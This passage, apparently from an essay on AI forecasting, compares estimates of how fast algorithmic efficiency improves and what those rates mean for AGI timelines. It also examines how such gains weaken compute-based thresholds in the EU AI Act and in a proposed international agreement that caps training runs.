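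The staff's guesses look too pessimistic in hindsight. Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time for language models corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.1. Epoch AI's more recent best guess, a 10-fold gain a year including post-training, corresponds to 2.5. Under the 2023 distribution, the chance of a multiplier that high was about one in 300.

### Five years at different rates

The table applies each assumed rate for five years, with no ceiling.

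| Halving time | Where the rate comes from | Gain after five years | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | Roughly Cotra's rate | 4× | 25 |
| 25 months | Slow end of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval | 5× | 21 |
| 19 months | Superforecasters, for ImageNet | 9× | 16 |
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown | 13× | 13 |
| 14 months | Epoch AI's model, after the median discount | 21× | 11 |
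| 9 months | Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate | 100× | 7.5 |
| 4 months | Fast end of their interval | 33,000× | 3.3 |

Erdil and Besiroglu's interval alone runs from 5-fold to 33,000-fold, nearly four orders of magnitude, before anyone has asked whether vision resembles anything else.

In Epoch AI's model, uncertainty about the vision rate affects the forecast more than uncertainty about the transfer multiplier. The 80% interval for the vision rate gives five-year gains between 17-fold and 7,500-fold, which differ by a factor of about 450. The 80% interval for the transfer multiplier, applied to the central vision rate, gives gains between 5-fold and 300-fold, which differ by a factor of about 60. A forecaster using this model would therefore learn more from a better measurement of progress in vision than from a better guess at how vision relates to other fields, though measuring the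 other field directly would be better than either.

### What forecasts from 2025 and 2026 use

Most newer forecasts don't start from the vision rate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model and a later one from Epoch AI, GATE, kept Cotra's way of estimating how much computation advanced AI needs but stopped treating algorithmic progress as a fixed trend. They divide research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. The models then calculate the rate of progress, which rises as AI takes over more of the research. This still requires an estimate of how much efficiency each doubling of research yields, and vision is one of the few fields where anyone has tried to measure that.

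Updating the numbers moved the forecast more than revising the model's structure did. Davidson's structural changes moved Cotra's median from 2053 to 2043. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025 and got 2030.

Other forecasters extrapolate capability directly and leave out training efficiency. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that length doubles every 170 days, AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. The post expresses little confidence that the trend will last that long, partly because growth in computation will probably slow towards the end of that period.

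Redwood Research's later post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) measures the overall pace of AI progress in effective compute or "something like" the Epoch index. Its author had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025 but now expects it to be a good deal faster, in part because more useful AI speeds up AI research. The author had also expected AI to manage tasks about four times longer when the work was easy to verify than on METR's test suite, but the factor now seems to be about 20. Forecasters who drop the vision rate therefore still have to ask whether trends transfer, because a trend in task length on one kind of work can give badly wrong forecasts for another.

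### Thresholds in law

The rate also affects AI rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the FLOP, which may fall below a fixed threshold.

A tenfold gain in efficiency takes about eight years at Cotra's rate and four and a half at Hernandez and Brown's. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates for AI capabilities in general of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A tenfold gain would take about two years at the lower rate and under seven months at the higher one. The 60-fold figure is Scher's estimate of catch-up progress, the relevant kind for a regulator worried about others copying a dangerous model.

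Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an international agreement that bans training runs above a compute threshold and monitors large clusters of chips. Better algorithms weaken it in two ways. Developers at monitored sites could train a dangerous model without crossing the threshold, so governments would have to keep lowering it. Developers elsewhere could eventually train one on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett thinks the approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

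How soon a single card could train a large model depends largely on the assumed rate of efficiency improvement. A card that performs 10^14 operations a second would need about 3,000 years for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Efficiency would have to improve about 3,000-fold to cut this to one year, which would take around 15 years if it doubles every 16 months, seven if it improves 3-fold a year and two if it improves 60-fold a year. These estimates ignore the card's limited memory, which would probably rule out training a large model for longer.

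The 60-fold rate can't last long enough to be a basis for a law. After five years of it, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 1.3 × 10^16, a twentieth of what AlexNet took. But even a short period at that rate would cause problems. If a legislature reviews its threshold every two years, the efficiency gain between reviews is about 3-fold at the vision rate of one doubling every 16 months, 9-fold at 3-fold a year, and 3,600-fold at 60-fold a year.

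The agreement Barnett describes would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, so algorithmic progress should be slower after it took effect than any rate measured so far. Barnett expects such restrictions to be hard to verify, and considers algorithmic progress made before then almost impossible to reverse.
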